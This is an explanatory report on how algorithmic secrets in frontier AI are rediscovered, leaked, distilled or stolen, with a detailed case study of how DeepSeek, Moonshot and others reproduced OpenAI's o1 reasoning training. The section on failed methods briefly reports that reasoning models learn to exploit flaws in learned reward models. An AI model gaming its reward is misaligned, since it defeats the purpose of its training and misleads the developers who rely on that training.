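# Rediscovery, leakage and theft of algorithmic secrets in frontier AI

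## What algorithmic secrets are and how they stop being secret

Developers build large AI systems from computing power (compute), data, and methods. Methods are the know-how for turning compute and data into a capable model, such as how to structure the network, which text to train on, how to further train a model that can already predict text, and how to run the finished model cheaply. An algorithmic secret is a method that its owner has not disclosed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other frontier labs hold many of these secrets, and a good part of the competition among these labs, and between American and Chinese developers, depends on how long the secrets last.

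The secrecy is fairly recent. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that labs had published nearly everything until a couple of years earlier. They published the basic recipe of training ever larger transformers (the network design behind almost all language models) on internet text, along with many of the refinements. Then the leading labs stopped publishing their advances.

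By late 2026, AI companies were keeping methods secret even from the readers of their auditors' reports. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". When the chair of a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not hand over the full text, and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

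### Three kinds of method

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the American policy research institute RAND, gives the most systematic treatment of algorithmic secrets. It defines an algorithmic insight as a novel technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system's efficiency, performance or similar qualities. The definition covers both the concept and its working implementation. It excludes compute, raw datasets, the trained model, and machine-learning knowledge that is already public, unless someone has packaged that knowledge into a proprietary implementation.

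Algorithmic secrets can include methods for cleaning or generating text, but not the text itself. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data. If so, a lab's know-how about data could be among its more valuable secrets.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort methods by the stage at which they act. Training methods shape the model from the start. One example is a rule for dividing a fixed compute budget between a bigger network and more text; DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" result moved the field towards more text. Post-training methods improve a model that has already learned to predict text, usually at low cost. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Inference methods are used when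 the finished model is running. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next few words and the large model checks them, which saves time. Researchers have published all of these methods; secret methods are of the same general type, but their developers have kept them in-house.

### What a method is worth

Researchers use effective compute to measure the gains from better methods and bigger data centres on one scale. It is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better methods, relative to an older baseline. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. With its 2025 methods, it would have needed 10²⁶ operations to reach the same performance. The efficiency gain is 10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10²⁵), or a little over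 3, and the new run has an effective compute of 10²⁶ operations in 2025 terms.

How fast methods improve is much less certain than the arithmetic. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use a figure of about threefold a year. It comes from language models of 2012 to 2023, for which the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved roughly every eight months. Training compute also grows about fivefold a year, so effective compute grows about fifteenfold. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates the yearly gain from software at around sixfold. Epoch AI's essay on software progress gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Even at the low end of that interval, a year of undisclosed methods would be worth as much as doubling the owner's computers.

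One weakness in these estimates concerns secrecy. An earlier paper by the same author as the Epoch AI essay assumed that all labs have equally good methods at any given date, which the essay now calls clearly false. Parker Whitfill, a critic, argued that because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the paper's figure. Labs keep methods from one another, so the public record doesn't separate progress across the field from the leading lab's advantage over the others.

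### Methods compared with weights

The other thing worth stealing from an AI lab is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Weights are stored in one very large file, and anyone who copies it and has the hardware to run it has a working model at once. A single file can also be confined. RAND's earlier study of weight security recommends keeping weights on servers and off laptops, even at a modest level of protection. Labs can't confine a method this way, because researchers have to write it down and discuss it, and they still remember it when they leave work.

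A thief who takes a method gains the ability to make better models but doesn't get a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with RLHF. A rival that had learned the technique before its publication would have had nothing to deploy that day, but could have improved every language model it trained from then on. Aschenbrenner considered the reverse case in 2024, writing that the weights of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would do little for China without the methods used to produce them. Weights and methods overlap somewhat, because weights can reveal part of how their owner built the model.

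All this assumes the recipient can use the method. A training recipe is little use without compute, data and capable engineers, though someone who lacks them could still sell it to a better-equipped buyer. Some methods also help more at larger scale. In another of Davidson's made-up examples, mixture of experts (a design in which only part of the network processes each word) improves efficiency by 1.1 times in a training run of 10²⁰ operations and by 4 times in a run of 10²⁵.

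Some measurements support this pattern. In experiments that Epoch AI reviews, the transformer's advantage over an older design, the LSTM, was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. Those runs are tiny, and applying the trend to frontier models means extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. If the trend holds even roughly, the same secret is worth more to a lab with a large cluster than to one with a small cluster. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) similarly argues that, when labs compete, methods of this kind benefit those with plenty of compute more than those short of it.

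### Why some methods are harder to keep than others

The most prominent secret in recent history is how reasoning models are trained. Language models go through two main stages of training (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The reward can come from human judgement, as in RLHF, or from an automatic check that a sum is right or a program runs. Researchers call the latter reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, largely through training of this kind, to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024.

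The gain was large. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), on the Japanese site oaoage, lists scores on Anthropic's capability index that accompany Kaplan's article. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 predict text about equally well, but GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 scores 137; it predicts text clearly better than either but is not a reasoning model.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name six properties that affect how hard a method is to protect and how much a rival would want it. They mention in passing two examples that lie near opposite ends of the range. One is the concept of a reasoning model, which they class as easy to notice from outside, and the other is a custom training pipeline that takes tens of thousands of lines of code. Most of the entries below are inferences from the nature of these two examples.

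| Property | The bare idea of a reasoning model | A large training pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Size: how much information it contains | A sentence or two | Tens of thousands of lines of code; too much to memorise |
| Access: who needs it for their work | Researchers, product staff, executives | Many engineers, most of whom need only a part |
| Medium: where it exists | Conversation, slides, memory | Code, settings, internal documents, team habits |
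| Observability: whether outsiders can detect it | High: users can see that the model reasons before answering | Low: the finished model shows little of it |
| Transferability: how well it works elsewhere | High: it suits almost any strong language model | Partial: much of it fits the owner's own hardware and software |
| Shelf life: how long it stays valuable to its holder alone | Short once the product is on sale | Longer, though newer versions overtake it |

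A method's shelf life depends on how soon something better replaces it, which ends its value, and how soon somebody else finds it, which ends its exclusivity. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some methods give an advantage for weeks and others for years. Estimating a half-life from that range, meaning the time after which half of a set of secrets are no longer exclusive, is a separate statistical problem.

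Even a very valuable method can be compact. Participants in RAND's expert workshop pointed out that an overheard phone call or a chat at a party could have given away the attention mechanism central to the transformer. This is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who catalogue 44 ways of obtaining a method and five levels of defence, put so much weight on limiting who knows what. Aschenbrenner was scathing about lab security but thought the secrets could be defended. He compared labs to quantitative trading firms, which mostly keep their secrets even though an hour's conversation could give a competitor a firm's whole advantage. He guessed that only dozens of people at a lab need the implementation details of a given breakthrough, while more need the general idea.

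His distinction matters because a single product contains both the idea and the pipeline. A lab that sells a reasoning model reveals the idea on launch day but may keep the pipeline secret for much longer, so the question of when "the secret" of o1 got out has no single answer.

### The routes out

A lab can lose its exclusive hold on a method in several ways.

Publication is the simplest. The owner, or an outsider who found the same thing, prints it, and everyone gets whatever the paper contains.

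Rediscovery means that a rival works out the method itself, often helped by a clue that it exists. Epoch AI describes a "four minute mile" effect, named after the running record that others soon matched, in which competitors put serious effort into reproducing something once one lab has shown it is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, and several labs followed o1 within months. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) starts from the observation that the cost of reproducing a demonstrated capability tends to fall over time, as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads.

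Leakage covers gossip, press reports, accidental publication and staff moves. Staff moves are important enough to consider separately, because researchers who change employers bring judgement that was never written down, including their memory of which approaches failed.

Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a rival model's answers, differs from the other routes because it transfers ability without revealing how the rival trained the original. But Epoch AI notes that broad reasoning ability still typically requires large-scale reinforcement learning, so the copier has to build much of the system for that anyway.

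Theft is the taking of protected information by unlawful means, whether by an employee who copies files or by an intruder.

A stolen document can be sent across the world in seconds, while rediscovery takes months of experiments. Epoch AI points out that even a lab that understood a competitor's innovations on the day of release would still need a training run of, say, three months before it had a model that used them.

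The law also treats these ways of losing a secret differently. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Trade-secret law generally lets a rival discover the same information independently but punishes theft. An employee can lawfully change jobs but usually can't take the employer's files along. The law on distillation is unsettled. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* leaves open whether the extracted material can be a trade secret and whether extracting it can be misappropriation.

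Real cases often combine several routes. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled o1 on several benchmarks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues credit DeepSeek's success partly to its own algorithmic innovations, in which they include distillation from reasoning models. Mondaq reports that OpenAI alleges DeepSeek built R1 partly from ChatGPT's outputs. Someone who treats the whole episode as rediscovery will conclude that a lab's methods are easy to work out, while someone who treats it as distillation will conclude that the methods may still be safe and that the lab should watch its customers more closely.

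The routes also differ in who learns the secret. Publication reveals it to everyone, while a departing researcher or a thief may reveal it to only one competitor, and the original owner may never find out. In that case, two labs have the method but the public still does not.

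## How rivals reproduced OpenAI's o1 reasoning training

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 without explaining how to build it. By late January 2025, two Chinese companies had matched its scores in competition mathematics and published their methods. This is the best documented rediscovery in frontier AI. The record includes OpenAI's announcement, the guesses outsiders made when they had little other information, and papers in which the rivals describe what worked and, in DeepSeek's case, what failed.

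### From Q* to o1

The first hints of o1 came out in November 2023, almost ten months before its release. That month, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) reported that several staff researchers had written to the board before the dismissal about a powerful discovery that they said could threaten humanity. Fortune (2023) reported that after Reuters contacted OpenAI, the company acknowledged in an internal email a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), which some employees thought might be a breakthrough. Q* could reportedly ace basic mathematical tests.

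A competitor could infer from this that OpenAI had made progress on mathematical reasoning, but could not tell how, or whether the excitement was justified.

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its reasoning model o1, and published results for o1 itself, which was stronger but not yet released. One of the main tests was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. On the 2024 problems, with one attempt at each, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o averaged 9.3%, o1-preview 44.6% and o1 74.4%.

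*Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's post announcing o1, disclosed that the model had learned through large-scale reinforcement learning on its own chain of thought. It had learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the current one wasn't working. OpenAI also published two graphs in which o1's AIME accuracy rose steadily with compute, one for compute used in reinforcement learning and the other for compute the finished model used to think. Both graphs plot compute on a logarithmic scale, so each gain of the same size requires multiplying the compute. Even so, competitors could see from the graphs that the method kept improving with scale.

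OpenAI did not disclose what it rewarded the model for, which problems it trained on, or how large the model was. It published a few full chains of thought as samples but hid the rest from customers, citing "competitive advantage" as one reason.

### What outsiders guessed

Soon after the launch, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), published a detailed guess about o1's methods in his newsletter, Interconnects. In *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, he proposed that o1 combined two known techniques. During training, a process reward model would score every step of a chain of thought, so that o1 could learn where an argument went wrong as well as whether the answer was right. When a customer asked a question, o1 would search for an answer by writing several candidates for each next step, rating them, and continuing from a good one.

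Lambert had reasonable grounds for this. OpenAI charged $15 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) of input to o1-preview, as much as Anthropic charged for its large Claude 3 Opus, and $60 per million tokens of output. Lambert thought o1 was no bigger than GPT-4o, so the high prices suggested that something other than model size was using extra compute. The graph of accuracy against thinking also suggested that OpenAI could adjust how much thinking o1 did, for example by changing the number of candidates per step. And AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program and one of the great successes of reinforcement learning, had relied on search. An OpenAI representative had told developers that o1 was a "model" and "not a system", which was evidence against Lambert's view, but he suspected that this description was incomplete.

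If he was right, o1 would be expensive to copy. He expected an open version to need good process reward models and costly example reasoning from skilled annotators, and to be harder to build than an open copy of ChatGPT had been.

By early December Lambert had changed his mind. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* starts from a lecture by the computer scientist Sasha Rush, who had listed four "suspects" for o1's method: guessing and checking, process rewards, search in the style of DeepMind's AlphaZero, and learning to correct mistakes. Lambert argued that process rewards and search were unnecessary. On this view, o1 was a single model that wrote one long chain of thought, and OpenAI had trained it at great scale on problems with checkable answers. OpenAI could also have produced the thinking graph without a setting for how long the model thought, by sampling many answers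 to each problem, sorting them by length and plotting the accuracy of each batch.

Lambert also had evidence from his own lab, Ai2, which had trained a model called Tülu 3 with rewards for correct outcomes only. When the researchers ran that training for longer than was useful, the model started writing phrases like "wait, let me check that" several times in one answer. Lambert still expected OpenAI to use other language models to find errors in failed chains of thought and suggest corrections, a step that DeepSeek's later recipe omitted. But less than three months after the announcement, he had published the core of the method, drawing on OpenAI's public statements, Rush's lecture, conversations with colleagues and his own lab's experiments.

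### The first copies

By then several imitators had working models. On 20 November 2024, 69 days after OpenAI's announcement, DeepSeek (2024) put a preview called R1-Lite online. DeepSeek claimed that the model matched o1-preview on AIME and on MATH, another set of competition problems, and published its own graph showing accuracy rising as the model reasoned for longer. According to *Reasoning Revealed*, R1-Lite used a smaller base model than DeepSeek's existing one, which had 236 billion parameters. A forum post from the same day, *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, rated R1-Lite better than o1-preview at maths, similar at coding and worse at other tasks.

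Hu (2024) started a public list of papers on reproducing o1, and about two months later grouped R1-Lite with two other Chinese models, K0-Math from Moonshot AI's Kimi series and QwQ, which Alibaba's Qwen team also released in November. Google followed in December with an experimental model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released the full R1 with its weights and a paper on its training. Moonshot released Kimi k1.5 with a technical report the same day. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February.

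These release dates show only roughly when each lab had the method. Epoch AI reports a rumour, which it finds believable, that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If the rumour is true, Anthropic could train such models about five months before it released one.

### How the reproduced method works

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, and R1 is a more polished version for the public. Training for R1-Zero began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had so far only gone through pretraining. It then repeated this loop:

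1. The model writes 16 different answers to the same question, each with its own chain of thought.
2. A program checks each answer. It compares the result of a maths problem with the known solution, or runs submitted code against a set of tests. A correct maths answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. A separate reward, with the same weight, encourages the model to put its reasoning between the required markers.
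3. The program scores each answer relative to the others in its group.
4. An update to the model's parameters makes the answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

The reward depends on whether the final answer is right, not on how good the reasoning is.

The formula for the relative score, which researchers call the advantage, is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) ÷ std(r₁, …, rₙ)

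Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, n is the number of answers in the group, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are.

If the model writes eight answers to a hard problem and two are right, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. Each right answer scores (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer scores (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. The update strongly promotes the two right answers and mildly discourages the six wrong ones. If the model gets six of the eight right later in training, each right answer scores only +0.58 and each wrong one scores −1.73. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, no answer differs from the average, so the group provides no training signal. Training therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

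The format reward is part of the same calculation, so if all eight answers use the markers properly, each earns the same bonus, the mean rises by that amount, and the scores don't change.

Two safeguards limit the update. One is a cap, written ε, on how much a single update can gain by changing an answer's probability. With a cap of 0.2, for example, the model gains nothing further once a good answer is 1.2 times as likely as before, or once a bad answer is down to 0.8 times its old probability. The other safeguard is a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model. For each question, the quantity that training tries to maximise is the average over the group of

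min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β × drift

where ρᵢ is the answer's new probability divided by its old one, the clip function holds ρᵢ between the two limits, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

The main advantage of this algorithm, called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), is that it saves memory. The standard alternative, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model of about the same size to predict the reward, and compares each answer's actual reward with that prediction. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, so it doesn't need the second model.

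DeepSeek published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method and used it to improve a small maths model. The paper's formula for the advantage was the same, but most of the settings were different.

| | DeepSeekMath, February 2024 | R1-Zero, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7 billion parameters, already trained on worked solutions | 671 billion parameters, pretraining only |
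| Source of the reward | A learned reward model | Automatic checks of the answer and its format |
| Answers per question | 64 | 16 |
| Longest answer allowed | 1,024 tokens | 32,768 tokens, later 65,536 |
| Strength of the drift penalty (β) | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| Result | MATH score rose from 46.8% to 51.7% | AIME 2024 score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% |

The two results come from different tests, and AIME is much harder. But the earlier model could not have learned to think at length, because it was limited to about a page and a half of text. R1-Zero's limit was at least 32 times as long, and its penalty for changing its behaviour was much weaker.

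R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer over 10,400 training steps of 32 questions each. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training, and its use jumped after step 8,000. DeepSeek hadn't shown the model examples of this behaviour during the reinforcement learning, but it found that the web pages used in pretraining included many answers written by OpenAI models. It says it didn't add them deliberately.

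R1-Zero was good at maths, but its answers were unpleasant to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand readable chains of thought and then ran reinforcement learning. Next it trained on about 800,000 selected examples, roughly a quarter of which had nothing to do with reasoning, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. The extra stages raised the AIME score by only two points, from 77.9% to 79.8%, so R1-Zero's simple training loop had already supplied nearly all of the mathematical ability. They did make the model usable as a product, and its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general writing and instruction-following, rose from 24.7% to 87.6%.

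### A second recipe, and the methods that failed

Moonshot arrived at much the same method with a different algorithm. *Kimi k1.5* (2025) describes giving a right answer a reward of 1 and a wrong answer 0, then subtracting the group's average reward. The training doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and its update rule comes from another family of algorithms. Before reinforcement learning, Moonshot trained the model on a small set of checked reasoning examples. It then allowed chains of thought and answers of up to 128,000 tokens, and found that performance kept improving as it raised the limit.

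Moonshot put much of its effort into choosing the problems. The team left out multiple-choice, true-or-false and proof questions, because a model can get credit for these with bad reasoning. It also asked a model to guess each answer without thinking, and dropped any problem the model got right within eight tries. The team added a reward for brevity to stop answers from growing without limit. Among the correct answers in a group, the shortest received a bonus of 0.5 and the longest a penalty of 0.5.

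The agreement between the two companies suggests that GRPO was not essential. DeepSeek's own tests support this, since PPO came close to GRPO on MATH after the researchers carefully tuned one of PPO's settings. The day after R1's release, Lambert judged in Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* that the data and the reward mattered most and that many of the smaller details were interchangeable.

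Both companies also did without the two techniques that Lambert had first suspected, though DeepSeek had tried them. *DeepSeek-R1* reports three problems with process reward models. It's hard to define what counts as one step of a general argument, and hard to judge whether a step is correct. The reasoning model also learns to exploit flaws in a learned reward model, so the developers have to keep retraining the reward model.

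DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind AlphaGo, which explores a tree of possible moves and concentrates on the most promising branches. There are vastly more ways to continue a text than legal moves in a chess position. DeepSeek capped the number of branches, but the search then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also needed a model that could judge unfinished answers, which was hard to train. DeepSeek adds that its failures don't prove that either method is incapable of producing a good reasoning model.

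*Kimi k1.5* suggests that judging unfinished answers might do harm. If a model takes a wrong step, notices and recovers, a judge of partial answers would penalise the wrong step and teach the model never to take it. A reward for the final answer credits the whole chain of reasoning, including the recovery, so the model learns to work by trial and error.

Model size was a less obvious obstacle. DeepSeek began with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which repeated themselves as their answers got longer and showed no meaningful improvement on AIME. The gains appeared only when the team moved to models of 32 billion parameters or more. A lab that had tried the right method on a small model in 2023 could easily have concluded that it didn't work.

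### How close the copies came

The table gives scores on AIME 2024 with one attempt per problem. The figures for OpenAI's models are OpenAI's own.

| Model | Made public | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | May 2024 | 9.3% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 44.6% |
| o1, as first announced | September 2024 | 74.4% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | November 2024 | 50.0% |
| o1, December version | December 2024 | 79.2% |
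| Kimi k1.5 | January 2025 | 77.5% |
| R1-Zero | January 2025 | 77.9% |
| R1 | January 2025 | 79.8% |

R1's 0.6-point lead over the December version of o1 is negligible, because an AIME paper has only 15 problems and each is worth almost seven points. The problems were also public before DeepSeek finished collecting its pretraining data. DeepSeek removed passages that matched test questions, but it concedes that such a filter can't catch paraphrases.

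R1 matched o1 less completely outside mathematics. It scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 75.7% for o1. On SimpleQA, which tests factual knowledge, it scored 30.1% against 47.0%. The two were about level in competitive programming. By then OpenAI also had a stronger successor to o1, called o3, which it had not yet released to the public, and Interconnects judged that OpenAI was probably still ahead technically.

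For customers that was enough to change the price. OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens of o1's output, and DeepSeek charged $2.19 for R1's.

Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations in total and offers a "speculative guesstimate" of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. Most of this tenfold difference comes from the base models. The estimate for o1 assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and that the reasoning training added little. Most of R1's total also comes from its base model, DeepSeek-V3, whose pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual rule of thumb of six per active parameter per token. The figures therefore don't show that DeepSeek reproduced the method with a tenth of the compute, because how much OpenAI used for reinforcement learning remains unknown.

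DeepSeek's spending on that stage is public. The final training of R1-Zero and R1, including preparing examples, used 147,000 GPU-hours, or about $294,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. The two main runs took 198 and roughly 80 hours on 512 GPUs, or less than 12 of the 130 days between OpenAI's announcement and R1's release. These figures exclude the base model and all failed experiments.

### Four months or a year and a half

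How long OpenAI's secret lasted depends on the starting date used. Reporting on the boardroom crisis suggests that OpenAI made the Q* discovery around the summer of 2023.

| Clock starts | Until R1-Lite (20 November 2024) | Until R1 (20 January 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported invention, about summer 2023 | About 16 months | About 18 months |
| Reuters report, 23 November 2023 | 12 months | 14 months |
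| Announcement of o1, 12 September 2024 | 69 days | 130 days |

The bottom row measures how quickly a capable rival can reproduce a method once it knows the method works, which is the relevant interval for what happens after a product launch. To estimate how much of a head start a lab gets from a discovery, the longer interval in the top row is more useful because it comes closer to measuring how long OpenAI had the method to itself.

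The longer figure is also the less certain of the two, because it assumes that Q* in 2023 was essentially the method behind o1, and there is little public evidence for this. Interconnects described Q* as a forerunner that used some kind of tree search to find good chains of thought, but this was a guess. OpenAI may have needed most of the intervening year to turn a promising result into a method that worked at scale, in which case there was no finished method to steal in 2023. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had probably finished developing o1 some time before it announced the model, but doesn't know how long before.

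The end of the interval is also uncertain. R1-Lite matched only the weaker o1-preview, and only in some subjects. If the rumour about Anthropic is right, Anthropic also had the method before the end of September 2024, and the public saw no sign of this for months.

### Why it happened so quickly

One explanation is the "four minute mile" effect: o1's announcement proved that the method worked. The timing fits, because at least four companies besides OpenAI released reasoning models within about four months of the announcement, and none had done so in the ten months after the Q* reports. DeepSeek's first experiments with small models failed, as did its attempts to use process rewards and tree search. Without proof that the method could work, a team might well have given up. Interconnects similarly concluded from R1 that technical recipes don't usually protect a company for long once rivals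 have a proof of concept or a leak to motivate them.

Another explanation is that OpenAI said too much. *Kimi k1.5* cites OpenAI when introducing the idea of training a model to produce chains of thought through reinforcement learning, which is direct evidence that the disclosure was useful. The two graphs also showed rivals what success should look like, and DeepSeek published its own version of the thinking graph with R1-Lite. But the disclosure was compatible with all four of Rush's suspects, and Lambert, who trained models for a living, first inferred the wrong design from it. OpenAI didn't say that checking the final answer was enough, the fact that would have saved rivals the most work.

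Rivals might also have soon found the idea anyway, because similar work was already under way. GRPO was public. A 2022 method called STaR had improved a model by repeatedly training it on whichever of its own chains of thought led to correct answers, and Ai2 was rewarding Tülu 3 for verified answers before R1 came out. *DeepSeek-R1* also mentions reinforcement learning experiments on a 7-billion-parameter maths model from Alibaba "prior to the launch" of o1. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME, against 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-trained version. If DeepSeek ran those experiments before o1 launched on 12 September 2024, it already had a small reasoning model of its own by then. But the phrase may mean only that Alibaba released the base model before the launch, since the sentence is meant to show that the base model hadn't been trained on a reasoning model's output.

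This account's weakness is that nobody outside OpenAI had published a strong result. *Kimi k1.5* notes that earlier published work on this kind of reinforcement learning had not produced competitive models. The ingredients had been available for months, but no one had publicly combined a large base model, very long answers and thousands of training steps on problems whose answers were checked. The wait for DeepSeek's own base model may explain part of the delay, since the company released DeepSeek-V3 only in December 2024, a month before R1.

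The earlier research probably explains why rivals were able to reproduce o1 in months, and the proof that it worked explains why they all did so at the same time. OpenAI's description of the method seems to have mattered less, although it's hard to separate from the proof because both came out in the same post. A vaguer post might have led rivals to spend some extra weeks experimenting with tree search, but it would not have hidden the scores, or the fact that the model spent time thinking before it answered, which any customer could see. Until then, rivals didn't have the method because OpenAI hadn't released it, and that lasted for more than a year if the reported invention date is right.

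## What slows reproduction once the idea is known

In January 2025, DeepSeek published a paper on R1's training and let anyone download the finished model, which gave outsiders far more to work with than OpenAI had given DeepSeek. Several teams that tried to repeat the training still couldn't match DeepSeek's scores by following the paper alone.

DeepSeek's R1 paper lacked practical details. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to replicate the model, notes that DeepSeek released neither its training data nor the configurations it used. DeepSeek also left out the hyperparameters for the small models it trained on R1's answers. Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training starts, such as the size of each update. DeepSeek published many of R1-Zero's settings only in September 2025, in a longer version of the paper in *Nature*.

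### How far Open R1 got

Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025) tried to rebuild the missing pieces of DeepSeek's R1 in public. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, started the project within days of R1's release and planned three steps. It would first train small models on reasoning written by R1, as DeepSeek had done. It would then reproduce the pure reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, and finally the full training sequence from base model to finished model.

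Hugging Face completed the first step, distillation, on 26 May 2025, 126 days after R1's release. DeepSeek had taken about as long, 130 days, to release R1 after OpenAI announced o1. Hugging Face's 7-billion-parameter model scored 52.7% on AIME 2024, against 51.3% for DeepSeek's model of the same size, but 89.0% against 93.5% on an easier maths test. But distillation doesn't require knowing how R1 learned to reason. A year later, the project's page still described the project as a work in progress and didn't report that either of the other two steps was complete. Other groups had published open versions of the second step by then, so Hugging Face may have had less reason to finish.

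The project also found it hard to tell whether a copy was as good as the original. DeepSeek had averaged between 4 and 64 answers per question, depending on the test, but didn't say how many it used for each test. When Hugging Face ran DeepSeek's released models through AIME 2024, the largest scored 63.0%, not the 70.0% DeepSeek had reported, while the smallest scored 30.7% instead of 28.9%. These were DeepSeek's exact weights, so the differences came entirely from the testing. A rival with a perfect copy could have measured it at seven points below the reported score and looked for a mistake in its training.

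### Training data

DeepSeek never released the roughly 800,000 examples on which it trained R1 and its smaller models. Within weeks, outsiders were using R1 to generate substitutes. Zhang and colleagues compare eight of these datasets, which range from 817 worked solutions to 1.4 million. Training on two of them, AM and Light-R1, produced 32-billion-parameter models that scored 72.7% and 73.0% on AIME 2024, against 72.6% for DeepSeek's model of that size. The Light-R1 result is more trustworthy because its developers reported removing test questions from the training data, while AM's developers did not report doing so. OpenAI's rivals couldn't have generated training data from o1 in the same way, because OpenAI hid its full chains of thought.

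Reinforcement learning needs a different kind of data, namely problems whose answers a program can check reliably. If the program marks a right answer wrong, training pushes the model away from good reasoning. Such errors can be common. Bespoke Labs, which built one of the eight datasets, used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge whether R1's maths answers were correct. It kept 73% of the examples this way, compared with 25% with a rule-based checker. In another project, DeepScaleR's developers removed problems that were too easy. They also removed problems that a model never solved, because they found that these often contain errors or have answers no program can verify.

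Many of these choices look obvious once published. By the time of the survey, several teams were removing multiple-choice questions and proofs, as Moonshot had done for Kimi k1.5. But each team had to collect, clean and test its own problems, because the R1 paper didn't include any.

### Settings: the 17-point gap in DAPO

The best measurement of how much the missing details mattered comes from *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper by a team led by ByteDance and Tsinghua University. The team trained Qwen2.5-32B, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter base model. Their plain run of GRPO, DeepSeek's algorithm, reached only 30% on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek had reported 47% after applying its R1-Zero method to the same model. (R1-Zero itself scored much higher, but its base model was about twenty times as large.)

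The team then made five changes, one after another.

| Change | AIME 2024 score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% | |
| Ignore answers that hit the length limit | 36% | 6 |
| Let unlikely words gain probability faster | 38% | 2 |
| Penalise answers gradually as they near the limit | 41% | 3 |
| Give every token equal weight | 42% | 1 |
| Use only problems with mixed results | 50% | 8 |

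Two of the changes concern answer length. The plain run penalized any answer that reached the length limit, even if its reasoning was sound, which gave the model misleading signals about good reasoning. The team first ignored those answers, then later added a penalty that grows as an answer approaches the limit.

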